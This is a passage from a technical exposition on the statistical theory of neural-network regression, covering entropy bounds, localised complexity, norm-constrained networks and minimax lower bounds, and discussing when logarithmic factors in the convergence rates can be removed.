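The first ratio requires F to be large enough to approximate the targets, and the second prevents F from being much larger than necessary. For their deep networks, Ou and Bölcskei split the second ratio into three factors. The first compares the entropy of the networks at radius $\varepsilon^2$ with their entropy at radius $\varepsilon$, and is bounded by a constant because squaring $\varepsilon$ at most doubles the logarithm. The second compares the entropy of the targets at two radii that differ only by a constant factor. The third compares the entropy of the networks with that of the targets at the same radius, and is bounded only if the approximation is as efficient as the entropy of the networks allows.

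For Schmidt-Hieber's networks, the available bound on the second ratio is of order $\log^3 n$, which is the factor in his rate. For Lipschitz targets in one variable, his class has order $n^{1/3}\log n$ weights, with entropy of order $\log^2 n$ per weight. Ou and Bölcskei's class has only order $n^{1/6}$ weights, with entropy of order $n^{1/6}$ per weight, and its networks use almost all the digits of each weight to describe the target.

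### Other shapes, dimensions and degrees of smoothness

Ou and Bölcskei state their regression result for very deep networks, by which they mean that the depth grows at least in proportion to the width. Most theorems in this field use a depth that is at most logarithmic in the width. But their own approximation and entropy theorems imply the same rate for other shapes. The approximation error for width W and depth L is of order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$, provided that both exceed some constant. Choose any such W and L for which

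$$W^2L^2\log W\approx n^{1/3}.$$

The squared approximation error is then of order $n^{-2/3}$, and the entropy is at most a constant times

$$W^2L\,(L\log W+\log n)=W^2L^2\log W\left(1+\frac{\log n}{L\log W}\right).$$

Either W or L must be at least about $n^{1/12}$, up to logarithms, so L log W is at least of order log n and the bracket stays bounded. The entropy is of order $n^{1/3}$ for every such shape, including networks of fixed depth and width of order $n^{1/6}/\sqrt{\log n}$.

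At fixed depth, the logarithm disappears in a different way. The precision term is as large as the depth part, so each weight still has entropy of order log n. But the network has only about $n^{1/3}/\log n$ weights, fewer than the pieces it has to describe. The factor log W in the approximation theorem allows this because each weight can encode several pieces of the target. In the earlier network with one hidden layer, each weight also has entropy of order log n but encodes only one piece, so the logarithm remains. A rate without logarithms is therefore possible without great depth, but only if the approximation theorem makes full use of every digit of the weights.

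For more variables, Ou and Bölcskei say that the logarithms also disappear for Lipschitz functions of any number of inputs, but they give the details only for one. The calculation itself extends easily. Suppose that networks of fixed width with bounded weights had an error of order $L^{-2\alpha/d}$ for targets of smoothness α. With L of order $\sqrt N$, the squared error would be $L^{-4\alpha/d}=n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. The entropy would be of order

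$$L\,(L+\log n)\approx N,$$

and the rate would be minimax for every α and d. Kohler and Langer have such an approximation theorem for unlimited weights, so the missing part is the bound on the weights. Nagler's theorem has since removed the logarithm for all these targets.

The depth of the very deep networks also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At a million observations and smoothness 1, a depth of $\sqrt N$ is 10 for one input, about 32 for two and about 316 for ten. These figures set the constant to one, but the constant in Ou and Bölcskei's theorem is greater than two, and its exact value is not given.

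## What happens when weight norms, not parameter counts, limit the network?

A bound of order p/n on the stochastic error is useful only when p is much smaller than n. Once a network has as many parameters as observations, the bound is about 1, no better than for an estimator that ignores the data. Many networks have far more parameters than observations. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, mention AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, for which p/n is 50. Removing the logarithm from p log(1/ε) would not help, because the factor p would remain.

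Linear prediction suggests measuring the size of a function class by the norm of its weights instead of their number. Take the functions $x \mapsto w\cdot x$ with $|w| \le M$ and inputs of length at most 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their largest correlation with random signs $s_i$ is $M/n$ times the length of $\sum_i s_iX_i$, and the expected length is at most $\sqrt n$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most $M/\sqrt n$, however many coordinates the inputs have. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) start from this example in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* and look for bounds of the same kind for networks.

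### A budget for the weights

Consider a network with one hidden layer of W ReLU units and inputs of length at most 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{W} a_i\,\big(w_i\cdot(x,1)\big)_+, \qquad t_+ = \max(t,0).$$

The last coordinate of $w_i$ is the unit's bias. Yang and Zhou place no limit on W but require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{W}|a_i|\,|w_i| \le M,$$

where M is the weight-norm budget. Multiplying $w_i$ by a positive number and dividing $a_i$ by the same number changes neither the function nor the sum, so we can take every $w_i$ to have length 1. The budget then limits the sum of the $|a_i|$. Splitting one unit into two identical halves costs nothing, so the width can grow while M stays fixed.

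With infinitely many units, the sum becomes an integral over unit vectors v,

$$f(x) = \int \big(v\cdot(x,1)\big)_+\,d\mu(v),$$

where μ is a measure that can take negative values. The variation space consists of all functions of this form, and the norm of a function is the smallest total mass of any μ that represents it. Write $F_M$ for the functions with norm at most M. This class contains the networks of every width with budget M, so an entropy bound for $F_M$ applies to all of them at once.

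In one variable, the budget mainly limits the total change in slope. The hat function from the earlier counterexample, with slopes 1 and −1, uses between 4 and 5.7 units of budget regardless of its width. With a fixed budget, a narrow hat must be low, which limits how far a network can bend towards a single noisy observation.

Wang and Lin show how such a budget takes over from the parameter count as a network widens. They penalise a similar sum of weights, and their stochastic error is of order

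$$\min\left\{\frac{Wd\log n}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right\}.$$

With ten inputs, a million observations and constants set to one, the first term is smaller up to about 85 units. Beyond that, the second term keeps the bound at 0.012, while the first term reaches 1.4 at 10,000 units. The second term has only the slow rate, with a power of 1/2 in n. Yang and Zhou improve this power by localising.

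### The local complexity of a shallow network

The first step is to replace a function in $F_M$ by a network with k units. A simple way is to draw k units at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their coefficients, and average them. The average has the right mean, and its root-mean-square error is of order $M/\sqrt k$ in any dimension. Neighbouring units compute nearly the same function, however, and more careful choices exploit this. Yang and Zhou use a theorem with an error of order

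$$M\,k^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$$

in the supremum norm. An error of ε thus requires k of order $(M/\varepsilon)^{2d/(d+3)}$.

The next step is to cover the networks with k units. The unit vectors $v_i$ lie on a d-dimensional sphere, and a grid of order $(M/\varepsilon)^d$ points is fine enough. The k coefficients need a grid of about $(M/\varepsilon)^k$ points, up to constants in the base. The logarithm of the total count is at most a constant times $k\log(1+M/\varepsilon)$, where the constant depends on d. Inserting k gives

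$$\log N(\varepsilon, F_M) \le C\left(\frac M\varepsilon\right)^{2d/(d+3)}\log\left(1+\frac M\varepsilon\right).$$

The entropy exponent is ρ = 2d/(d+3), with an additional logarithm. The exponent equals 1/2 for one input, 1 for three and about 1.54 for ten. It stays below 2 in every dimension, so Dudley's integral converges. Random sampling alone would have given ρ = 2.

For functions within δ of zero on the sample, the integral runs up to δ. Yang and Zhou start it at a small positive cutoff, bound the logarithm there by a multiple of log(nM/δ), and take it out of the integral. What remains is

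$$\int_0^\delta \left(\frac Mt\right)^{d/(d+3)}dt = \frac{d+3}{3}\,M^{d/(d+3)}\,\delta^{3/(d+3)},$$

so for sub-Gaussian noise of level σ the local complexity satisfies

$$G(\delta) \le C\,\sigma\,\delta^{3/(d+3)}M^{d/(d+3)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(nM/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad 0<\delta\le M.$$

The bound holds for every width and every set of inputs in the unit ball.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta^2$ gives the critical radius. Yang and Zhou take

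$$\delta^2 \approx M^{2d/(2d+3)}\,n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\,\log(nM),$$

and the same quantity, up to constants, covers the step from observed inputs to new ones.

### Two rates for networks of any width

Suppose the observations lie between −B and B, and we clip the fitted network at B. Yang and Zhou prove two rates that hold with high probability.

If the target belongs to the variation space with norm at most 1, M can be any constant of at least 1, and the width must be at least of order $n^{d/(2d+3)}$. The prediction error is then at most of order

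$$n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n.$$

If the target lies in a Hölder ball with α < (d+3)/2, the budget has to grow, because functions with a fixed budget do not come arbitrarily close to every target. The squared approximation error is of order $M^{-4\alpha/(d+3-2\alpha)}$ once the network is wide enough. Balancing it against $\delta^2$ leads to

$$M \approx n^{(d+3-2\alpha)/(2d+4\alpha)},$$

and for widths of at least order $n^{d/(d+2\alpha)}$ the prediction error is at most of order

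$$n^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}\log n.$$

For a regression function of one variable with smoothness 1 and a million observations, with constants set to one, this means a budget of 100 and at least 100 units, and the guarantee is the same for a network with a billion units.

For α > (d+3)/2, the whole Hölder ball fits into the variation space with a constant budget, so the theorem for that space applies, but its rate no longer improves with α. For d = 1 and α = 3, the theorem gives the exponent 4/5, while the minimax exponent is 6/7.

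Earlier work by the same authors used the complexity of the whole class, which is of order $M/\sqrt n$. Balancing that against the approximation error gives $n^{-2\alpha/(d+3+2\alpha)}$ for the Hölder ball, and holding $M$ constant gives $n^{-1/2}$ for the variation space, up to logarithms in both cases. For the Hölder ball with α = d = 1, localisation improves the rate from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-2/3}\log n$, or from 0.01 to 0.0014 at a million observations.

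In practice, people rarely impose a budget directly, but they often use weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. Since $|a|\,|w| \le (a^2+|w|^2)/2$, rescaling each unit so that $|a|=|w|$ makes half the sum of squares equal to the budget. Yang and Zhou use this to show that minimising with weight decay or with a penalty on the budget gives the same functions. Both reach the same rates if the penalty has the right coefficient, which is of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n$ for a target in the variation space.

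The fitted network's budget has no preset limit, so the proof must control it. Comparing the fit with the zero function shows only that the budget is at most $B^2$ divided by the penalty coefficient, a bound that grows almost like $n^{4/5}$ for one input. Yang and Zhou rescale functions whose budget is too large, much as the earlier proof shrank functions to the critical radius, and find that the fitted budget stays bounded.

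### The logarithm comes from the units

The proof does not need the cutoff, because the integral converges without it. If we keep the logarithm inside the integral and rescale by the radius δ, it behaves like the logarithm in a global bound p log(A/ε), and log(1 + M/δ) remains after integration. At δ = M this is a constant, so the complexity of the whole class is of order $M/\sqrt n$ with no logarithm. At the critical radius, M/δ is a power of n, so a factor of order log n returns.

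This logarithm comes from covering the units, because we choose a direction for each of the k units from a list of about $(M/\varepsilon)^d$. With one input, M = 1, ε = 0.01 and constants set to one, ten units are enough, but describing a direction and a coefficient for each raises the entropy from 10 to about 92. Ignoring the order of the units would not remove the logarithm, because the list contains many more directions than we choose from it.

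The power of the logarithm in the final rate is higher than necessary, however. Solving $G(\delta)=\delta^2$ exactly, rather than choosing a convenient larger radius, gives

$$\delta^2 \approx M^{2d/(2d+3)}\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)}$$

when M is at most a power of n. The rates then become $(\log n/n)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ and $(\log n/n)^{2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$, if the budget for Hölder targets is chosen with n/log n in place of n. For ten inputs and a target in the variation space, the logarithm has the power 13/23 instead of 1.

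This difference matters because localisation improves the rate only slightly in high dimensions. With ten inputs, it raises the exponent from 1/2 to 13/23. With constants set to one, $n^{-13/23}\log n$ falls below the non-localised rate $n^{-1/2}$ only beyond about $5\times10^{27}$ observations. With the smaller power of the logarithm, it does so beyond about $5\times10^{12}$.

### Does a sharper entropy bound remove it?

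Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, determine the entropy of $F_1$ without a logarithm. In mean square over a bounded region of input space, with all parts of the region weighted equally, it is of order

$$\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)},$$

and they prove both the upper and the lower bound. A companion paper, *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the corresponding approximation exponent cannot be improved, even if only the largest outer coefficient is bounded rather than their sum.

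Earlier proofs covered the set of units with small balls, which is also what Yang and Zhou do. Siegel and Xu instead use the fact that a unit's output changes smoothly with its parameters. For units that depend on d parameters with smoothness s, they show that $2^m$ balls of radius of order

$$m^{-1/2-s/d}$$

cover the class. For a ReLU unit s is 3/2, which gives the entropy above. To see why, move the kink of the unit by a small distance η. The derivative of the output with respect to the bias changes from 0 to 1, or back, at the inputs that the kink passes. These inputs fill a strip of width proportional to η, so the derivative changes by order $\sqrt\eta$ in mean square. The output therefore has one full derivative and half of another.

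If the same entropy bound held on the sample, Dudley's integral would give a squared critical radius of order $M^{2d/(2d+3)}n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, with no logarithmic factor. But the sample norm puts weight 1/n on each observed input and none elsewhere. If all the inputs lie on one hyperplane, a kink can cross all of them at once, changing the derivative by 1 however small η is, so only s = 1 is available. Yang and Zhou's theorem allows such inputs because it makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed over the ball.

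With s = 1, the theorem still gives an entropy bound without a logarithm, but with the larger exponent 2d/(d+2). Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, obtain this exponent for a closely related class, which measures each unit's inner weights by the sum of their absolute values. Their rate for the prediction error is

$$n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)},$$

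with no logarithm, and it allows unbounded noise. The table compares the rates for a fixed budget at a million observations, with all constants set to one.

| Inputs d | Whole class, $n^{-1/2}$ | Liu, Dadi and Cevher | Yang and Zhou | Yang and Zhou without log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.000032 | 0.00022 | 0.000016 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.00018 | 0.0014 | 0.00010 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00053 | 0.0056 | 0.00041 |

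In all three dimensions, the logarithmic factor increases the rate by more than the better exponent reduces it. With ten inputs, Yang and Zhou's rate becomes smaller only beyond $10^{124}$ observations. It is still the better result asymptotically, and it has the minimax exponent.

There are two obvious ways to get the better exponent without a logarithm. One is to assume that the inputs have a bounded density. A strip of width η then contains at most roughly a fraction η of the sample, as long as η is well above (log n)/n, so the half derivative is still available except at very fine scales. Siegel and Xu's theorem does not cover this case, and showing that the fine scales do not worsen the rate would take a separate argument. The other is to prove an entropy bound in the supremum norm with exponent 2d/(d+3) and no logarithm, which would hold for every sample. The approximation theorem that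 Yang and Zhou use already has no logarithm in that norm, so only the covering step is missing. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) still relies on a supremum-norm entropy bound that omits logarithmic factors.

### Deep networks with bounded spectral norms

For deep networks the usual budget is a product over layers. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and because the ReLU stretches nothing, the product of the spectral norms bounds the slope of the whole network. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, also bound the sum of the lengths of each matrix's rows. If layer i has spectral norm at most $s_i$ and row lengths adding up to at most $b_i$, and the inputs have mean square length at most 1, then

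$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le \frac{R^2\log(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad R = \prod_{i=1}^L s_i\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where distance is again root mean square on the sample.

Their proof covers one layer at a time. It writes each weight matrix as a weighted average of matrices with a single non-zero entry, then replaces the average with a few of these matrices drawn at random, as in the sampling argument for shallow networks. There are at most $2W^2$ such matrices, counting signs, so each draw adds at most $\log(2W^2)$ to the entropy, which depends on the width but not on ε. The later layers magnify the error made in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms. The power 2/3 comes from dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers.

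Since ρ = 2, Dudley's integral produces a logarithm of its own. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky start the integral at $n^{-3/2}$, which gives ³⁄₂ log n. For fixed R, the best cutoff would still leave about ½ log n. Their complexity bound is of order $R\log W\log n/\sqrt n$. They apply it to classification, but the complexity calculation is the same for regression. Localisation would not improve the power of n here, just as it does not for other classes with ρ = 2.

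### A bound without covering numbers

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky asked whether one could prove their theorem without covering numbers. Golowich and colleagues avoid them for a different norm, the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. If layer i has Frobenius norm at most $M_i$ and the inputs have length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

$$\frac{\big(1+\sqrt{2L\log 2}\big)\prod_{i=1}^LM_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

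It contains neither the width nor log n.

The proof removes the layers one by one. For a given layer, the largest correlation with the random signs occurs when a single row of the matrix has the whole Frobenius norm, so the layer acts like one unit. The contraction inequality then removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2. Applied directly, this gives $2^L$, as in earlier work. Golowich and colleagues first apply Jensen's inequality. If Z is the supremum of $\sum_is_if(X_i)$, then for any λ > 0

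$$\mathbb{E}\,Z \le \frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

The factors of 2 are now inside the logarithm and add only (L log 2)/λ. Once the last layer has been removed, only the length of $\sum_is_iX_i$ remains, as in linear prediction. Its mean is at most $\sqrt n$, and its fluctuations are sub-Gaussian, so they add a term proportional to λn. Choosing the best λ replaces the factor $2^L$ with one of order $\sqrt L$. For ten layers of norm 1 and a million observations, the bound falls from about 1 to 0.0047.

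This result requires bounds on the Frobenius norms. Golowich and colleagues prove that, if only the spectral norms are bounded, the complexity can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt{W/n}$ times their product. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm only in the first layer. The bound builds on a class for which the number of observations needed for accuracy ε grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$, and a lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable for the class. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) improves the factor $\sqrt L$. Its bound is never worse, and it does not depend on depth unless the limits on the spectral and Frobenius norms nearly coincide in almost all of the initial layers.

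These bounds are weak for regression because they measure the complexity of the whole class. With a fixed budget they give a stochastic error of order $n^{-1/2}$, and a better constant or a smaller power of L does not change the exponent. The complexity of the whole class cannot be much smaller than these bounds. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) proves a lower bound on it, using the fact that such a class contains linear functions with slopes proportional to the budget. The argument of Golowich and colleagues is difficult to localise because it removes one layer at a time, while the condition that f lies within δ of the target concerns all the layers together.

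### Recent work on deep norm-based rates

Recent results for deep regression still have this limitation. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) combines approximation theorems for norm-constrained networks with a complexity bound of order

$$M\sqrt{\frac{L+\log(d+1)}{n}},$$

where M now bounds a product over the layers. It compares this with size-based bounds of order $WL/\sqrt n$. For width 1,000, depth 10, ten inputs, M = 1 and a million observations, the two are about 0.0035 and 10 with constants set to one. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) derives rates for targets composed of simpler functions, using networks of any width. It also relies on existing bounds for the whole class and describes localised fast rates for deep over-parameterised networks as largely open.

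With one input, the slope bound already gives a fast rate for the stochastic error. A deep network whose spectral norms multiply to at most M has slope at most M. The entropy of functions on the unit interval with bounded values and slope at most M is of order M/ε for small ε, with no logarithmic factor. The localised integral then gives a squared critical radius of order $(M/n)^{2/3}$ for any width and depth. With two or more inputs, this argument gives no improvement, because functions of d inputs with bounded slope have entropy exponent d.

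The true entropy of deep norm-constrained classes is not known in general. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines variation spaces for each depth and shows that, for ReLU units, each one contains the shallower ones. Siegel and Xu's lower bound for shallow networks therefore also applies to the deep classes, so their entropy exponent is at least 2d/(d+3).

Norm constraints also create a separate problem for approximation. The constructions behind the best parameter-count rates use steep functions to locate the input's cube and bit extraction to recover the target's coefficients. Shi and colleagues point out that both techniques conflict with a fixed norm product. The functions become steeper as the cubes shrink, and the norms of the extraction networks grow without limit as the weights store more digits. Shi and colleagues replace the ordinary product of spectral norms with a "split"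 version and develop a new approximation method for networks that satisfy it.

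## When does the logarithm come from the proof, and when can no estimator avoid it?

The rates so far are upper bounds, so a logarithm in one of them does not show that the error contains one. The logarithm may appear because Dudley's integral overestimates how much noise the class can fit, because the class can in fact fit that much noise, or because the targets are so hard to estimate that every estimator's error contains a logarithm. We need lower bounds to distinguish these cases.

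### When Dudley's integral is too large

Take independent standard normal variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ and shrink them slowly:

$$X_k = \frac{Z_k}{\sqrt{1+\log k}}.$$

If $e_k$ is the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, the expected largest $X_k$ is the Gaussian width of the set of vectors $e_k/\sqrt{1+\log k}$. (The Gaussian width is the Gaussian complexity without the division by n.) It stays bounded as N grows. For t ≥ 2, adding up the normal tail probabilities gives

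$$P\big(\max_k X_k > t\big) \le \frac12\sum_{k=1}^N e^{-t^2(1+\log k)/2} \le \frac12\,e^{-t^2/2}\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac1{k^2} \le 0.83\,e^{-t^2/2},$$

and integrating this bound shows that the width is below 2.1 for every N.

Dudley's integral grows without limit as N grows. The first m vectors are orthogonal and have length at least $1/\sqrt{1+\log m}$, so a ball of radius just below $u = 1/\sqrt{2(1+\log m)}$ contains at most one of them. The entropy at u is therefore at least log m, which is $1/(2u^2) - 1$. The integrand is of order 1/u until m reaches N, so the integral is of order log log N. This growth is very slow, since log log N is 2.6 for N = $10^6$ and 5.4 for N = $10^{100}$. Every halving of the radius contributes about the same amount, as for the classes with entropy exponent 2. *Problem sheet # 3* includes this example as an exercise.

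Generic chaining, which Michel Talagrand developed from earlier work by Xavier Fernique, repairs the bound. Fix the number of centres at each level instead of the radius: one centre at level 0 and at most $2^{2^j}$ at level j, in a set $T_j$. The square root of the log of that number is proportional to $2^{j/2}$. Up to constants, the two bounds are

$$\text{Dudley: } \sum_{j\ge0} 2^{j/2}\,\sup_t d(t,T_j), \qquad \text{generic chaining: } \sup_t\,\sum_{j\ge0} 2^{j/2}\,d(t,T_j).$$

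Dudley's bound adds up the largest contribution at each level, even if different points attain it, whereas generic chaining adds up each point's contributions over all levels and then takes the largest total. In the example, let $T_j$ contain zero and the first $2^{2^j}-1$ vectors. The first vector left out of $T_j$ contributes about 1.2 to Dudley's sum at each of about $\log_2\log_2N$ levels. In generic chaining, a single vector contributes only at the levels before it joins $T_j$. Its contributions grow geometrically with the level and add up to at most 4.1.

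Talagrand proved that, for Gaussian processes, the best choice of the sets $T_j$ gives the true expected supremum up to a constant, but good sets can be hard to find. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) gives a more practical bound for symmetric convex sets. At each level it uses the entropy of a thinner subset, which often has an explicit description, and it is sharp in many cases where Dudley's bound is not.

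For networks evaluated on n inputs, generic chaining can improve on Dudley's integral by at most a factor of order log n. Each function is then a vector of n values, and for such vectors Dudley's integral exceeds Sudakov's lower bound by at most that factor. For a class with entropy p log(1/ε), the two bounds agree up to a constant, so generic chaining can improve the bound by at most a constant factor. Likewise, if the localised class F(δ) has entropy of order p log(1/δ) at radius δ/2, Sudakov's inequality shows that the logarithm belongs in its Gaussian complexity. It remains to determine whether networks near a target can have that much entropy.

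### Narrow bumps in unknown positions

They can if they are steep. Three ReLU units produce a triangular bump of height h on an interval of width w that starts at a:

$$\frac{2h}{w}\Big((x-a)_+ - 2\big(x-a-\tfrac w2\big)_+ + (x-a-w)_+\Big).$$

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit interval and the noise is normal. Divide the interval into k blocks, and each block into q cells of width w. A target has one bump in each block, in a cell unknown to the statistician. Each bump has squared norm $h^2w/3$, so the target has squared norm $\delta^2 = kh^2w/3$.

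There are $q^k$ such targets. At most $2^kq^{k/2}$ of them differ from a given target in fewer than half of the blocks. If we keep choosing targets that differ from all earlier choices in at least half of the blocks, we therefore get a list of at least

$$\frac{q^k}{2^kq^{k/2}} = \Big(\frac q4\Big)^{k/2}$$

targets. Each block in which two targets differ adds $2h^2w/3$ to their squared distance, so any two on the list are at least δ apart.

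Now draw the target at random from the list. Fano's inequality states that any guess at the target is wrong with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log(\text{length of the list})},$$

where I is the mutual information between the target and the data. To bound I, compare the data with pure noise. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (a measure of how well data can distinguish two distributions) is $n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and I cannot exceed it. If this is at most a quarter of the logarithm in the denominator, and the list has at least 16 members, every guess is wrong at least half the time. An estimator with error below δ/2 would identify the target. The expected prediction error of any estimator is therefore at least $\delta^2/8$ for some target on the list.

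The condition on the divergence holds if

$$w \le \frac{3\,\sigma^2\log(q/4)}{4\,h^2\,n}.$$

When k is at most $n^{1-\gamma}$ for some fixed γ > 0, log(q/4) is of order log n, and we can take a constant height h and a width w equal to a small constant times (log n)/n. No estimator then has a smaller worst-case error than order

$$\frac{k\log(n/k)}{n}.$$

*Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (2024) states the general principle that the minimax error is at least of order $\varepsilon^2$ if the local packing entropy at $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4 times the larger of $n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and $\log 2$. *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions* (2018) defines local packing entropy as the logarithm of the largest number of functions in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that are all more than a fixed fraction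 of $\varepsilon$ apart, maximised over the ball's centre.

A numerical example shows where the logarithm comes from. Let n = $10^6$, h = σ = 1 and w = (log n)/n, so that a bump covers about 14 observations. If we correlate the data in each cell with the shape of the bump, the standardised result averages 2.1 in cells that contain a bump. But there are about 72,000 cells, and the largest result from noise alone is about 4.3, so most bumps can't be distinguished from noise. The estimator that always predicts zero has error $\delta^2$, and no other estimator reduces the worst-case error by more than a factor of 8 when the width satisfies the condition above.

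For this class, the bound from the global entropy is the right one. A network with 3k units has order k parameters, and the localised integral with a global entropy bound gave (p/n) log(n/p). A local entropy bound with p of order k is impossible, because all the targets on the list lie within δ of zero and no ball of radius δ/3 covers two of them. The entropy of F(δ) at that radius is therefore at least (k/2) log(q/4), whereas a local bound would allow only a constant times k. The single hat used earlier to refute the local bound had one unknown position, but here there are k unknown positions, and each adds a logarithm to the entropy.

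The bumps have slopes of order n/log n, so a shallow network of this size needs large weights. Deep networks can represent the bumps with weights no larger than 1. Two equal units double a signal when the next layer adds them, so about $\log_2 n$ narrow layers can multiply a sum of low bumps by n. Networks of logarithmic depth, such as Schmidt-Hieber's, can therefore represent these targets too. The log-free rate of Ou and Bölcskei is consistent with the lower bound. The entropy of their class is of order $n^{1/3}$, so the class can contain at most order $n^{1/3}/\log n$ freely placed bumps, for which the lower bound is only $n^{-2/3}$.

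### The same logarithm in other problems

The same logarithm appears when estimating sparse vectors. If k of n unknown means are non-zero and we observe each mean once with noise of level σ, the best worst-case average squared error is of order $\sigma^2k\log(n/k)/n$. The cells in the bump problem correspond to the coordinates of the vector. If we knew which means were non-zero, the error would be of order $\sigma^2k/n$, so the factor $\log(n/k)$ comes from having to find them.

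*Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming* (2010) separates two sources of error. The target is a sum of s smooth functions, each of one variable, and the statistician does not know which s of the d variables matter. Finding them adds an error of order s log(d/s)/n. Estimating the functions adds s times the usual rate for one variable, without a logarithm.

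Replacing each triangular bump with a rectangle changes only the constants in the proof, so piecewise-constant signals with 2k + 1 pieces also have a lower bound of order k log(n/k)/n. For signals with a single jump, the argument gives a smaller bound. Consider functions that equal $\delta2^{j/2}$ on the interval from 0 to $2^{-j}$ and zero elsewhere. They all have norm δ, and any two are at least 0.76δ apart, but requiring heights of at most 1 leaves only about log n choices of j. The resulting lower bound is of order (log log n)/n.

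Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, find that searching a list of basis functions adds a similar logarithmic factor to their upper bound for density estimation. If the first k functions on the list approximate every density to within order $k^{-\alpha}$, the minimax rate is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. If the best k functions may lie anywhere among the first $k^\tau$, for some τ > 1, the entropy grows by at most a factor of log(1/ε), and the upper bound becomes $(n/\log n)^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. Their lower bound has no logarithm, so in general a logarithmic gap remains. They close it for one family of sparse expansions, provided the coefficients far down the list are small enough. The first k functions then approximate about as well as the best k, so no search is needed.

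### Least squares can fit noise with spikes

The bump targets are much rougher than a Hölder function. Could the logarithm also affect least squares when the target is smooth? For the error at the observed inputs, it can. Let the target be zero, and fit networks with one hidden layer of 3k units and unlimited weights. Multiplying a network by a constant gives another network in the class. At the minimiser $\hat f$, changing this constant slightly cannot improve the fit, so the correlation with the noise equals $\|\hat f\|_n^2$ and

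$$\|\hat f\|_n^2 = \max_f\left(\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_if(X_i) - \|f\|_n^2\right).$$

Any network now gives a lower bound. Sort the inputs into k groups of n/k neighbours. In each group, put a spike over the input with the largest noise, as high as the noise and too narrow to touch another input. The right-hand side is then the sum of the k squared maxima divided by n, or about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2k}{n}\log\frac nk.$$

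No choice of width avoids the logarithm in the worst case over targets with slope at most 1. A network of width $k$ cannot follow a fine enough zigzag, which leaves a squared error of order $k^{-2}$. If the target is zero, the same network fits the noise, which gives a squared error of order $(k \log n)/n$. Whatever the width, the larger of these two errors is at least of order $(\log n/n)^{2/3}$, while the minimax rate is $n^{-2/3}$.

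This rules out a log-free bound on the unclipped fit at the observed inputs, which is the quantity that the basic inequality controls. It leaves open whether the prediction error must include the logarithm, because a spike over a single observation can be so narrow that a new input rarely hits it, and clipping the fitted network lowers the spike.

### Bounded slopes leave fewer positions

If slopes cannot exceed 1, a bump of width w has height at most w/2 and squared norm at most $w^3/12$. To carry the same signal as a bump of height 1 and width (log n)/n, it needs a width of

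$$w = \left(\frac{4\log n}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

At a million observations this is 0.038, and only 26 such bumps fit side by side, instead of 72,000. Approximating a target with slope at most 1 takes about $n^{1/3}$ pieces, which is 100 at this sample size. A network of that size leaves no spare positions to search, so the argument yields no logarithm.

Bounding the slope does not restore the local entropy bound for every network size. If k is much smaller than $n^{1/3}$, there are many more positions than bumps, and each bump's position still adds a term of order log n. The single hat used earlier also had slope 1. But bounding the slope does keep the squared critical radius at most of order $n^{-2/3}$, however many units the network has, as with the deep networks of bounded spectral norm. For a network with about $n^{1/3}$ parameters, this bound is of order p/n.

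### When the targets decide

Whether any estimator can avoid a logarithm depends on the targets, and for most nonparametric classes Yang and Barron give the answer. Let M(ε) be the logarithm of the largest number of targets that are all more than ε apart, which equals the metric entropy up to a factor of 2 in the radius. They assume that the targets are uniformly bounded, that the noise is normal, and that the class is rich:

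$$\liminf_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{M(\varepsilon/2)}{M(\varepsilon)} > 1.$$

The minimax prediction error is then of order $\varepsilon_n^2$, where $M(\varepsilon_n) = n\varepsilon_n^2$.

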